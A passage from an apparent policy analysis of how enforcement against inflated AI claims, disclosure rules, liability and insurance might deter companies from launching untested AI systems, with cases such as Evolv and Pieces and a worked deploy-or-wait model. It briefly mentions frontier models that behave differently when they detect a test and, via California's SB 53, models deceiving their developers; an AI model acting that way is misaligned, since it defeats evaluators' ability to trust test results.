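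Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its error rate (Healthcare Dive). It paid nothing but agreed to explain in its advertising what its accuracy measures mean (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*). It also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end it after one year.

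An error rate as low as 1 in 100,000 is hard to prove. If Pieces meant one summary in 100,000, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. It had more than 5.4 million summaries to draw from, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but someone would have to compare each one checked with the patient's record. When he announced the settlement, the attorney general gave no error rate of his own and identified no injured patient, so the case shows that Texas doubted the company's evidence but doesn't show that the software was dangerous.

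The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies is more clearly linked to an injury. Evolv sells AI-powered scanners meant to detect weapons, and more than 800 US schools had them when the FTC brought its case in November 2024. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In its complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC says that the scanners detect only metal, much like the metal detectors that Evolv claimed to improve on.

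The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms of its settlement with Evolv, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Evolv can no longer make claims about detection, false alarms or test results without reliable evidence. It also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had bought 15 or more scanners, or if they had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because the trial had shown them how well the scanners worked.

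The order didn't fine Evolv or require it to remove or improve any scanner. Some Utah schools have reported problems with the scanners, while others value them as a deterrent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software for home security systems, claimed that its software had no racial or gender bias. It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for the claim about bias. The final order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $51,744.

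In December 2023, the FTC announced a much tougher order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that the company had used face recognition in hundreds of stores without reasonable procedures to prevent harm to consumers, and banned it from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC could act on how Rite Aid used the system because the law it enforces forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. It can therefore stop a careless deployment, but here it acted only after the system had reached hundreds of stores.

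| Case | Claim | Reality, according to the authorities | What was false | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI used client data to pick investments | It lacked the AI it described | Having AI | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | Expert AI-driven forecasts | It misrepresented its use of AI | Having AI | $175,000 penalty |
| Nate | AI completed purchases | Contractors did the work | Having working AI | Founder charged, pleaded not guilty |
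| Presto | AI replaced human order-takers | People entered most or all orders | Whose AI it was and how well it worked | No fine |
| Kubient | AI caught far more advertising fraud | No actual data behind the claim | How well it worked | Former chief executive imprisoned, mainly over accounting |
| IntelliVision | Face recognition without bias | No adequate evidence | How well it worked | Must test before making claims |
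| Pieces | Severe errors below 1 in 100,000 | Figures probably inaccurate | How accurate and safe it was | Must explain its accuracy figures |
| Evolv | Scanners detected all weapons | They missed a knife used in a stabbing | How safe it was | Some schools could cancel |

The table omits GenesisAI because the SEC's allegations concerned its revenue, valuation and customers. Performance is hard to separate from safety in medicine and security, where a wrong answer can lead to injury, so a false accuracy figure matters much more at a hospital than at a drive-through.

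### Lawsuits by investors

Investors can sue as a group when they think a company's false statements cost them money. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), produced with Stanford Law School, counts 15 such lawsuits related to AI in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and seven in 2023.

These lawsuits made up $385 billion of the $529 billion in Cornerstone's disclosure-loss index for the half-year. The index adds up the fall in each company's market value from the trading day before the period covered by the lawsuit ends to the trading day after. That period usually ends when the supposed truth comes out. The index is not an estimate of damages, since it includes the effect of any other news that arrived at the same time. Unlike an abnormal return, it doesn't subtract the movement of the market. If a company worth $1 trillion falls 10% while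 the market falls 4%, the index includes the full $100 billion.

Three of the AI lawsuits, all against giant companies, also account for roughly $374 billion of the $385 billion total. The other twelve average about $1 billion each.

Most of the 15 lawsuits have little to do with companies that announce they are adopting AI. Seven concern the development of AI products, and six concern data centres or other AI infrastructure. Only two are solely about companies using AI to improve existing products, and the number of such lawsuits has stayed between one and four a year since 2020. Litigation is a growing threat to AI suppliers, but there is little sign so far that adopters face a greater risk than before.

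The outcomes are also uncertain. Judges have dismissed the lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims and released General Motors from the one over Cruise. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that investors suing Boeing could not yet proceed as a class, because they had not shown how they would calculate their losses. Few cases reach a jury. Three securities class actions reached one in the first half of 2026, the most trials in one year since at least 2009, and none of them was about AI. Even if investors win, the money goes to shareholders who suffered losses, not to people injured by the product.

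### Does enforcement slow premature deployment?

Most of these cases punish false statements, so a company can avoid penalties by saying less, by launching the system it has been talking about, or by testing the system and reporting the results honestly. Only the last option clearly makes anyone safer. No published study seems to have measured which option companies choose.

In Karasan's sample of official filings, reports of AI in actual use kept rising after the SEC brought its first AI washing cases. The threat of enforcement may have slowed this growth, but it did not stop it.

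There is some evidence of companies making their claims true. After Presto learned of the SEC's investigation, it disclosed how heavily it relied on human workers. It later launched a version called "Pure AI", which took orders without off-site workers and called on restaurant staff only when the software detected that it couldn't finish an order (Restaurant Dive). The investigation may have made no difference, since Presto already had a reason to save money by removing the workers. But the workers had also been catching the software's mistakes, and removing that check matters far more in a system that reads X-rays than in one that takes burger orders.

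Fleischaker reports that the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body has objected to companies marketing AI features as available before releasing them. A company facing such an objection can withdraw the advertisement or rush to release the feature.

In the deploy-or-wait example, a fine for empty talk could lead the manager to launch the diagnostic tool early. With a $60 million share price gain, the manager did better by talking about the tool than by launching it, because an early launch had an expected long-run cost of $3 million. If the expected fine for empty talk is more than $3 million, the manager does better to launch. A 2.4% chance of a fine as large as Nikola's would be enough, while a fine as small as Delphia's would not change the manager's choice even if it were certain.

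In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) argues for more aggressive SEC enforcement against AI washing. Larger fines would probably protect investors better, but they could make the safety problem worse if regulators fined only companies that claim to have AI and don't.

The case for enforcement is much stronger when regulators also police claims about performance. An untested diagnostic tool brings the full $60 million share price gain only if investors and hospitals believe it works. If the company has to admit that it doesn't yet know how often the tool misses a tumour, and this cuts the gain below $7 million, the manager waits to launch. Lost sales would make an early launch even less attractive.

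False performance claims are also how unfit systems get into hospitals and schools. A school can't easily measure how many knives a scanner misses, so it relies on the seller's claims. Evolv also claimed that its scanners would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. A school that believed Evolv's claims about both detection and labour might have employed fewer guards at the door, leaving fewer people to find a knife the scanner missed. Stopping such claims protects people even if the company never changes its product, because buyers can turn it down or keep their other precautions.

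The cases against Pieces, Evolv and IntelliVision matter more for safety than the better-known ones against Delphia and Nate, but they came late and cost the companies little. The FTC acted against Evolv two years after the stabbing. An executive who expects to sell shares long before a regulator acts has little reason to worry about an order that restricts future advertising.

A company can also avoid these rules by saying nothing about accuracy. Regulators could catch this only if companies had to report how much testing they had done. The SEC's investor advisory committee recommended AI disclosures in December 2025, but those focus on board oversight and AI's effects on the business and its customers.

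The FTC is well placed to find out whether its orders change what companies do. For ten years, Evolv must record customer complaints and keep evidence that it is complying, and the agency can demand those records at any time. They could show whether Evolv responded by testing its scanners more thoroughly or only by advertising them more carefully.

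## Could disclosure rules reduce the reward for haste?

Disclosure rules could persuade some managers to wait, but only if outsiders can see how thoroughly a company has tested its system. No SEC rule requires companies to report that testing, and the agency is now trying to reduce what they have to disclose. A California law makes the largest AI developers publish safety assessments when they release a model, but it doesn't cover most companies that sell AI to hospitals.

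Investors who can't tell a tested system from an untested one will pay the same for both. In the deploy-or-wait example, launching the diagnostic tool early costs the company an expected $3 million in the long run. The manager puts a weight of 0.7 on that loss and 0.3 on the temporary share price gain, g, so the two balance when:

0.3 × g = 0.7 × $3 million, which gives g = $7 million

A disclosure rule therefore has to cut the $60 million gain below $7 million to make the manager wait. If investors learn that testing is incomplete, they should subtract the expected cost of $8 million from the company's value, but the gain would still be $52 million if they were as excited about the product as before. They also have to stop overrating the product. If every investor valued the launch correctly, the company would lose $3 million in value on launch day and the manager would wait.

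Many investors won't read a test report. Suppose the share price reflects a weighted average of two opinions, one from readers of the report, who value the launch correctly, and one from everyone else, who would pay $60 million for it. The readers then need about 84% of the weight to bring the gain below $7 million. If everyone else would pay only $10 million, which is closer to what Li found for AI talk, the readers need less than a quarter. Disclosure should therefore work better against small, ordinary rewards than against the large ones that investors offer in a boom.

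Even without a disclosure rule, a company with good test results has a reason to publish them, so investors should be able to treat silence as a bad sign. But AI products have few standard tests. Investors can't tell whether a silent company did badly, did well but is hiding its methods from rivals, or has no results that can be compared with those of other companies.

### What the SEC asks for

The SEC had adopted no AI-specific disclosure rules for listed companies by May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026). Companies only have to follow the general rules against misleading investors.

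Gerding (2024), who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, explained in *The State of Disclosure Review* how staff would apply those rules to AI. Staff would consider whether a company defines what it means by AI, describes risks specific to its own business, discusses its own current or planned uses instead of "generic buzz", and has a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. The statement has no legal force. The reasonable-basis criterion comes closest to a duty to test, but it applies only to companies that make such claims.

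SEC staff can follow up with letters asking a company to explain itself, and they later publish the exchange. According to the lawyer Mayme Donohue, letters in 2025 asked companies how they had developed and validated their AI, how far they depended on other firms, and what the AI really did. A company that has skimped on testing would find those questions awkward, but it may never receive them. *SEC Comment Letter Trend* (Mogilevich, Ho and Bee) found at least 92 staff comments on AI in a sample going back to 2021, whereas staff reviewed the annual reports of about 3,300 companies in fiscal year 2023 alone. *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season* (Breheny, Fox and Griffin) reports that the number of letters on all subjects fell in the year to June 2025.

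The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but can't make rules, asked for more on 4 December 2025. It adopted its recommendation by 14 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the terms:

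- Companies would define what they mean by AI, in their own words or with an existing official definition.
- They would disclose whether the board or one of its committees oversees the use of AI.
- They would report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their customers, if the effects are material.

The committee wanted to fit these disclosures into existing parts of the annual report and give companies up to a year to prepare. In its examples, medical companies would report how using AI affects their regulation, and airlines would explain how AI influences their prices. None of the three main requests is for test results. A board that questions engineers every month could publish the same sentence about oversight as one that glances at a slide once a year. The separate report on customers would be more useful because it would at least show which systems could hurt someone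 outside the company.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the idea the same day. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025), he said investors already learn under existing rules how AI affects a company's results, risks and business model, and he warned against "ever-expanding checklists". A long checklist may produce little more than careful legal wording, but materiality, the standard Atkins prefers, leaves out much of what matters for safety.

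The diagnostic tool shows why. Launching it early would cost the company an expected $8 million, or 0.16% of its $5 billion value. US courts consider both the likelihood and the size of an uncertain event when deciding whether investors needed to know about it, so the company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to disclose the unfinished tests. The total expected harm is $40 million, but four-fifths of it falls on people other than shareholders. Even if Atkins is right that existing rules give investors the information they need, those rules wouldn't make patients safer.

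The SEC has moved further from the committee's position since then. In January 2026 it began reviewing Regulation S-K, the main rules on what companies disclose outside their financial statements. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins asked for ways to avoid "compelling the disclosure of immaterial information". *A one-person quorum* (Behar, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the agency, says that by late October the rewrite was still only planned and the five-seat Commission had two members left. The enforcement division is still looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, but that doesn't require companies to publish test results.

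### What companies disclose now

Companies have written much more about AI risks without any new rule requiring it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies, and most of those that gave warnings, mentioned AI only as a risk and not in the description of their business. Some of them face real risks from other people's AI, such as fraud, but others may have added a warning because other companies had done so.

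The researchers then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology companies. They found broad standard wording in every group, though they did not measure how common it was. The technology companies often blamed possible harm on third parties misusing their systems and seldom acknowledged their own part in it. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. Cognizant, an IT services company, was more candid than most, telling investors that testing AI for accuracy and bias can be "complex, costly, and potentially impact our profit margins". A hurried manager would have the same reasons to do less testing.

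Crowell & Moring also repeat S&P 500 figures that the advisory committee used, in which 40% of companies provide AI-related disclosures and 15% describe board oversight of AI, but 60% view AI as a material risk. A company that reports AI as a material risk has disclosed something about it, so the 40% and 60% figures must count different things and are apparently hard to compare.

Guidance alone may make these statements longer without making them more useful. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures became more useful. The SEC adopted more specific cybersecurity rules in 2023.

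One reading of the finding by Jiang, Neyland and colleagues is that vague warnings soften investors' reaction to a later incident, which could make haste more attractive. In the deploy-or-wait example, a serious failure costs the company 4% of its value. If standard wording cut that loss to below 2.5%, the expected cost of launching early would be less than the $5 million of extra profit, and the manager would launch even without a share price gain. Nobody has shown that standard wording has an effect that large.

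### Publishing test results before launch

If a rule only requires companies to describe their testing, they will use standard wording. Requiring numbers would make weak testing harder to hide. For an X-ray program, a company could report how many hospitals and patients it tested the program on, whether it followed new patients or used old scans, how many tumours the program missed, and who ran the test. A company that sells its program to three hundred hospitals would then have to disclose that it tested it at only one.

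Experience with medical devices suggests that publication isn't enough by itself. For most AI devices, the FDA's public summaries already show whether the company reported clinical validation, yet companies have released many devices without it. Investors may not read the summaries, or they may read them and correctly expect hospitals to buy the devices anyway. Without a comparison group, we can't know whether companies would have tested even less if the summaries had been secret. Putting the same few numbers in the press release that announces the launch would at least show them to investors on the day the share price moves.

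California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires something similar for frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

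Whether the law applies depends on computing power and revenue, not a stock market listing, so it also covers private developers. But it would not have covered Uber's test car, and it won't cover a start-up that sells a small model for reading X-rays. It also lets developers choose their own tests and release a model that does badly on them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

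Even accurately reported test results can mislead if a frontier model behaves differently when it detects a test. For narrower products, the main danger is selective reporting. A company that runs ten tests can publish only the best result unless it has to register its tests in advance, as drug companies do with many clinical trials.

Investors care about their own losses, so even with perfect disclosure they will approve of an early launch if the added chance of failure is low enough for it to be profitable, however much harm falls on other people. Published results can help those people only if hospitals, patients or regulators also read them and can refuse the product.

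### A reasonable basis for performance claims

In a statement, Gerding asked companies to have the same kind of evidence for what they tell investors about AI as the FTC already requires for advertising. This would reduce the temporary gain from announcing AI adoption, since a company that can't claim without evidence that its tool finds 95% of tumours will find it harder to excite investors. It would also cost careful companies little, because they already have the evidence.

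Claims about the future are harder to police. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, a 1995 federal law, protects listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts if they add meaningful warnings. It can protect a forecast such as "We expect our tool to replace a second radiologist next year", but not a claim about the present such as "Our tool finds 95% of tumours". A company with weak test results therefore has a reason to talk about what its product will do, and managers can later feel pressure to launch on time to keep that promise.

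The protection doesn't stop the SEC from suing, and it doesn't apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public, when the temptation to exaggerate may be greatest. But Josh Bottum, an executive at Indemnify AI, told the SEC's advisory committee that companies could safely publish forward-looking figures about AI if they added proper warnings. Bottum's company may gain from such a rule, but his legal point is a fair answer to managers who say that lawyers won't let them publish numbers.

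The SEC could narrow the gap without removing the protection by requiring companies to report an AI system's test results so far next to any forecast of what it will do. A company with no results would have to say so. Some companies would stop making forecasts, which would give investors less information but also leave managers with fewer public deadlines to meet.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reports come too late to prevent the first harm, but they can change a manager's decision beforehand by making failures more likely to become public. The $7 million break-even assumes that every serious failure becomes public and costs the company $200 million. If only three-quarters become public, a share price gain of about $2.3 million is enough to favor deploying early. The manager has a reason to wait only if more than 62.5% of failures become public.

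Companies rarely volunteer the information, but several laws now require reports, or soon will:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 |
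| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | Without undue delay | Duty began August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the system | 15 days, or 10 if someone dies and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally due August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay |

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would postpone the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Older European rules already require makers of medical devices to report serious incidents, so the delay matters less for the diagnostic tool than for software that screens job applicants.

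The two American laws concern rare disasters. SB 53 limits incidents to events such as a death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. A missed tumour or a wrongly rejected loan wouldn't normally qualify. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

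California also keeps individual incident reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. This is reasonable because a company that records a near miss creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability already discourages companies from admitting technical limits. Confidential reports should be franker, and the state can use them to warn others or investigate. But investors can't lower their valuation of a company they can't identify, so these reports won't reduce the reward for haste unless the state acts on them.

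The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material. A similar rule for AI would inform investors of failures quickly, but each company would still decide which failures were material, and one injured patient seldom affects a large company's value. Requiring disclosure whenever AI injures someone would cover more of the relevant cases, though no disclosure requirement would ensure that reports are true. Cruise, for example, filed a false report after its 2023 crash.

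### Reporting profits less often

The SEC does link one proposal to short-termism. The proposal, dated 5 May 2026, would let listed US companies replace their quarterly reports with one report on the first half of the year, due 40 or 45 days after the half ends. The annual report would cover the rest. The stated reasons include reducing costs and short-term pressures, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. Public comments closed on 6 July (Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026)), and Behar still described the change as a plan in late October.

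If managers cut corners to meet profit forecasts, as the injury records studied by Caskey and Ozel suggest, fewer forecasts should mean fewer occasions to do it. But companies can announce AI adoption in a press release on any day, and the proposal doesn't stop them from holding quarterly earnings calls, where Li found the reward for AI talk. When the SEC asked about half-yearly reports in 2018, many of the companies in favour acknowledged that investors expect and value quarterly figures, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. Some companies would probably keep publishing them.

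Stein's model doesn't clearly support the change either. Luck averages out more over six months than over three, so investors could reasonably put more weight on each report when they forecast later earnings. Managers would then be tempted half as often, but more strongly each time.

Fewer reports would also leave investors knowing less. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify financial professionals, warned that the change would widen information gaps. Quarterly reports include updates on lawsuits and risks. If a company's diagnostic tool starts missing tumours in January, the next regular update is due by mid-May under the present rules and by mid-August under the proposal. The company might have to disclose a serious enough problem sooner,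 but smaller failures could stay out of its filings for three more months. The companies that choose to report less often may be those with the most to hide, though some will just want to save money.

On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed changing what companies disclose about executives' pay, which could also affect research on haste. The CHRO Association had expected simpler pay tables in *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves*. If simpler tables left out the dates when shares vest, outsiders would find it harder to check whether a chief executive launched a product just before selling shares.

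## Could liability rules make haste cost more?

Liability rules could make managers delay deployment if the company can afford to pay and victims can prove what harmed them. The rules wouldn't have to be severe to outweigh a small share price gain, but they would have to make the company pay for most of the harm to outweigh the gains investors offer in a boom.

In the deploy-or-wait example, launching early adds $40 million of expected harm and $5 million of profit, and the company pays for a fifth of the harm. If s is the share it pays and g is the temporary share price gain, the manager is indifferent when:

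0.3 × g = 0.7 × (s × $40 million − $5 million)

| Temporary gain (g) | Share of the harm (s) above which the manager waits |
|---|---|
| $0 | 12.5% |
| $10 million | 23% |
| $60 million | 77% |

Raising the company's share from 20% to 25% would therefore outweigh a $10 million gain. For a $60 million gain, the share would have to almost quadruple.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under a negligence rule, the company pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have. A formula named after the American judge Learned Hand requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If finishing the tests costs $5 million in lost profit and prevents $40 million of expected harm, launching early is negligent. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless.

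The economist Steven Shavell showed that, in ideal conditions, both strict liability and negligence rules can lead companies to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability they pay for all the harm they cause, and under negligence taking care is cheaper than paying damages. But under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the harm its product still causes, so it may sell a risky product too widely.

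Courts don't apply Hand's formula precisely. As Trout points out, they mostly compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. If every maker of diagnostic software launches after six weeks of testing, a court may not find a company careless for doing the same. Negligence rules therefore deter haste least when a whole industry is hurrying. Strict liability avoids this problem, and it doesn't require the court to decide how long the tests should have taken.

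### Where liability doesn't reach

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets sells the diagnostic tool. Under any liability rule, it can pay for at most 5% of a $1 billion disaster, so the added risk has an expected cost to the start-up of only $2 million, less than the extra profit. It would need about $232 million in assets before full liability outweighed a $10 million gain, and $768 million to outweigh a $60 million gain.

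Economists call such a company judgment-proof. According to Trout, studies of pollution provide strong evidence that companies in this position take less care. A nearly bankrupt company also has a small incentive to take more care, because the money it spends on safety would otherwise go to its victims if an accident happened. But this incentive matters little when accidents are rare.

The difficulty of proving causation also limits liability. If only half the victims can show that the software caused their injuries, the company pays for at most 50% of the harm, even under strict liability. That amount would exceed a $10 million gain but not a $60 million one.

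Managers may also have left by the time anyone sues. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, as saying that companies neglect rare accidents because managers hold their positions for only a few years and corporate strategies have to satisfy investors every quarter. Even if the company pays for all of the harm, a manager who puts more than 37% of the weight on today's share price will launch early for $60 million.

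### Europe's new product rules

The EU is about to make it easier to sue over faulty software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even when they are not at fault, and it explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May made that date one day earlier.

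The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a diagnostic tool that misses an occasional tumour, as any tool would, isn't necessarily defective. Courts also consider how the company presented the product. If the company told hospitals that the software could work without a radiologist, people were entitled to expect more of the software, which makes overselling riskier for the company.

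Several provisions deal with the problem of proof:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

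The company can rebut each of these presumptions, which will be easier if it has good test records.

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A company that skipped a trial can't defend itself by saying it didn't know what the trial would have shown, because the defence depends on what was knowable. The defence may be more useful to the developer of a frontier model that behaves well in every known test but badly afterwards.

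The directive also covers harm from a missing safety update, for as long as the manufacturer controls the software. This gives manufacturers a reason to act on the first warning, which Boeing and Cruise were slow to do. If a radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

The directive's main gap is financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a wrongly rejected loan. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear such losses from its own agent.

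A second proposal, which the European Commission made in 2022, would have helped people suing over fault, such as a lender's carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a careless company's AI caused the damage, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree.

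The withdrawal also leaves doubt about liability for accidents before launch. The product directive exempts a manufacturer that hasn't yet sold its product or put it into service, so it may not cover a model that causes damage during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes this doubt as part of a debate that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified.

In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who wants the rules to cover testing and development: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But that law mostly sets requirements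 for companies and doesn't provide compensation for victims, and some of it isn't yet in force.

### American lawsuits and bills

In the United States, injured people mostly rely on state law, and juries have begun to decide cases about driver-assistance systems. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend while the driver was reaching for his phone. The jury put the harm at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, making it liable for about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla contested.

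The share of the harm that a company pays can therefore vary widely. Tesla's share was 33% without punitive damages and 188% with them. In the example, a 33% share is enough to outweigh a $10 million gain but not a $60 million one. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

Whether a chatbot counts as a product is less clear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no verdict.

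A suit against OpenAI addresses haste more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week to launch its GPT-4o model ahead of Google, and that its valuation then rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI has denied responsibility. These are allegations, and OpenAI had no public share price. But such a suit can force a company to produce its test schedules and internal messages, which researchers who study premature deployment almost never see.

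Two Senate bills from 2025 would have opposite effects on how much of the harm the company has to pay for. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many suits over AI that professionals such as doctors use, as long as the developers published technical documentation about their models and weren't reckless.

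Protecting companies from liability in exchange for disclosure could easily backfire. If the diagnostic company pays for none of the harm, an early launch earns it $5 million, and the manager launches even if disclosure removes the whole share price gain. Investors would have to cut the company's value by about $12 million for launching early to make the manager wait, and they would have little reason to do so because the harm would no longer cost them anything. The exchange could still work if hospitals read the disclosures and refused to buy.

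### Who should pay when one company builds on another's AI?

Many companies that sell AI products rent the underlying model from a supplier. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each business, the businesses decide on their own safety training, and finally they compete for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money in fines and lost reputation, so each one's cost per sale is:

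cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the safety data the business collects itself and n is the supplier's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the supplier's data suits each business less well than its own. The size of b reflects how much accidents cost, β is how fast more data reduces them, and a is the cost that no amount of data removes.

Each business aims for a certain level of safety and adds whatever the supplier's training lacks. Higher penalties raise that target, but less than proportionally. If β is 1, doubling b makes businesses aim for 41% more safety data, which cuts avoidable accidents by 29%.

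Competition usually makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because the one with the lowest accident costs can take customers from the others. The supplier spends too little by that measure. Suppose it could spend $6 million on training that would save ten businesses $1 million each. If it can recover only half of those savings through the fees it negotiates, it would receive $5 million, so it doesn't spend the money.

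With flat subscription fees, an even split of the savings and ρ at one half, for example, the supplier collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The products become less safe if the businesses have come to rely on the supplier entirely, but otherwise the businesses may fill the gap themselves at greater expense.

In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards for either the supplier or the businesses never reduce total safety investment. Strict standards cut profits and may drive the supplier out of the market or stop businesses from using AI. A moderate standard for the supplier can raise the industry's profits, because it forces the supplier to make an investment that the businesses would together have been willing to pay for.

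Moving part of the existing liability from the businesses to the supplier changes only the fees, which rise to cover it. Adding new liability usually increases safety spending, but can reduce that spending if most accidents are unavoidable, because the extra cost then mainly makes AI less profitable to use.

That result assumes everyone can pay. If a start-up goes bankrupt after its X-ray software injures patients, it matters a great deal whether the patients can also sue the model's supplier. The EU directive allows this if a defect in the supplier's component made the whole product defective.

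Tsoy's model is purely theoretical and covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. It assumes that regulators enforce their standards perfectly, and its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. The model supports the view that penalties increase spending on safety, but it can't show whether they delay launches because it doesn't include a share price or a launch date.

### Compulsory insurance

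Insurance could address both the company that can't pay and the manager who won't be there. An insurer charges for the risk now, so a future accident becomes a present cost. Suppose the diagnostic company is insured for its fifth of the harm, and launching early raises its premium by the expected $8 million. If investors subtract the premium from the company's value straight away, it counts in full against both today's price and long-run profit:

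0.3 × $10 million + 0.7 × $5 million − $8 million = −$1.5 million

The manager now waits despite the $10 million gain from deploying early, although the company still pays for only 20% of the harm. For a $60 million gain, the manager would still deploy early.

Insurance discourages haste only if the insurer can tell how thoroughly the company has tested. If the premium is the same either way, insurance creates what economists call moral hazard. The company has less reason to wait than it would without insurance, because it no longer pays for the harm and saves nothing by waiting.

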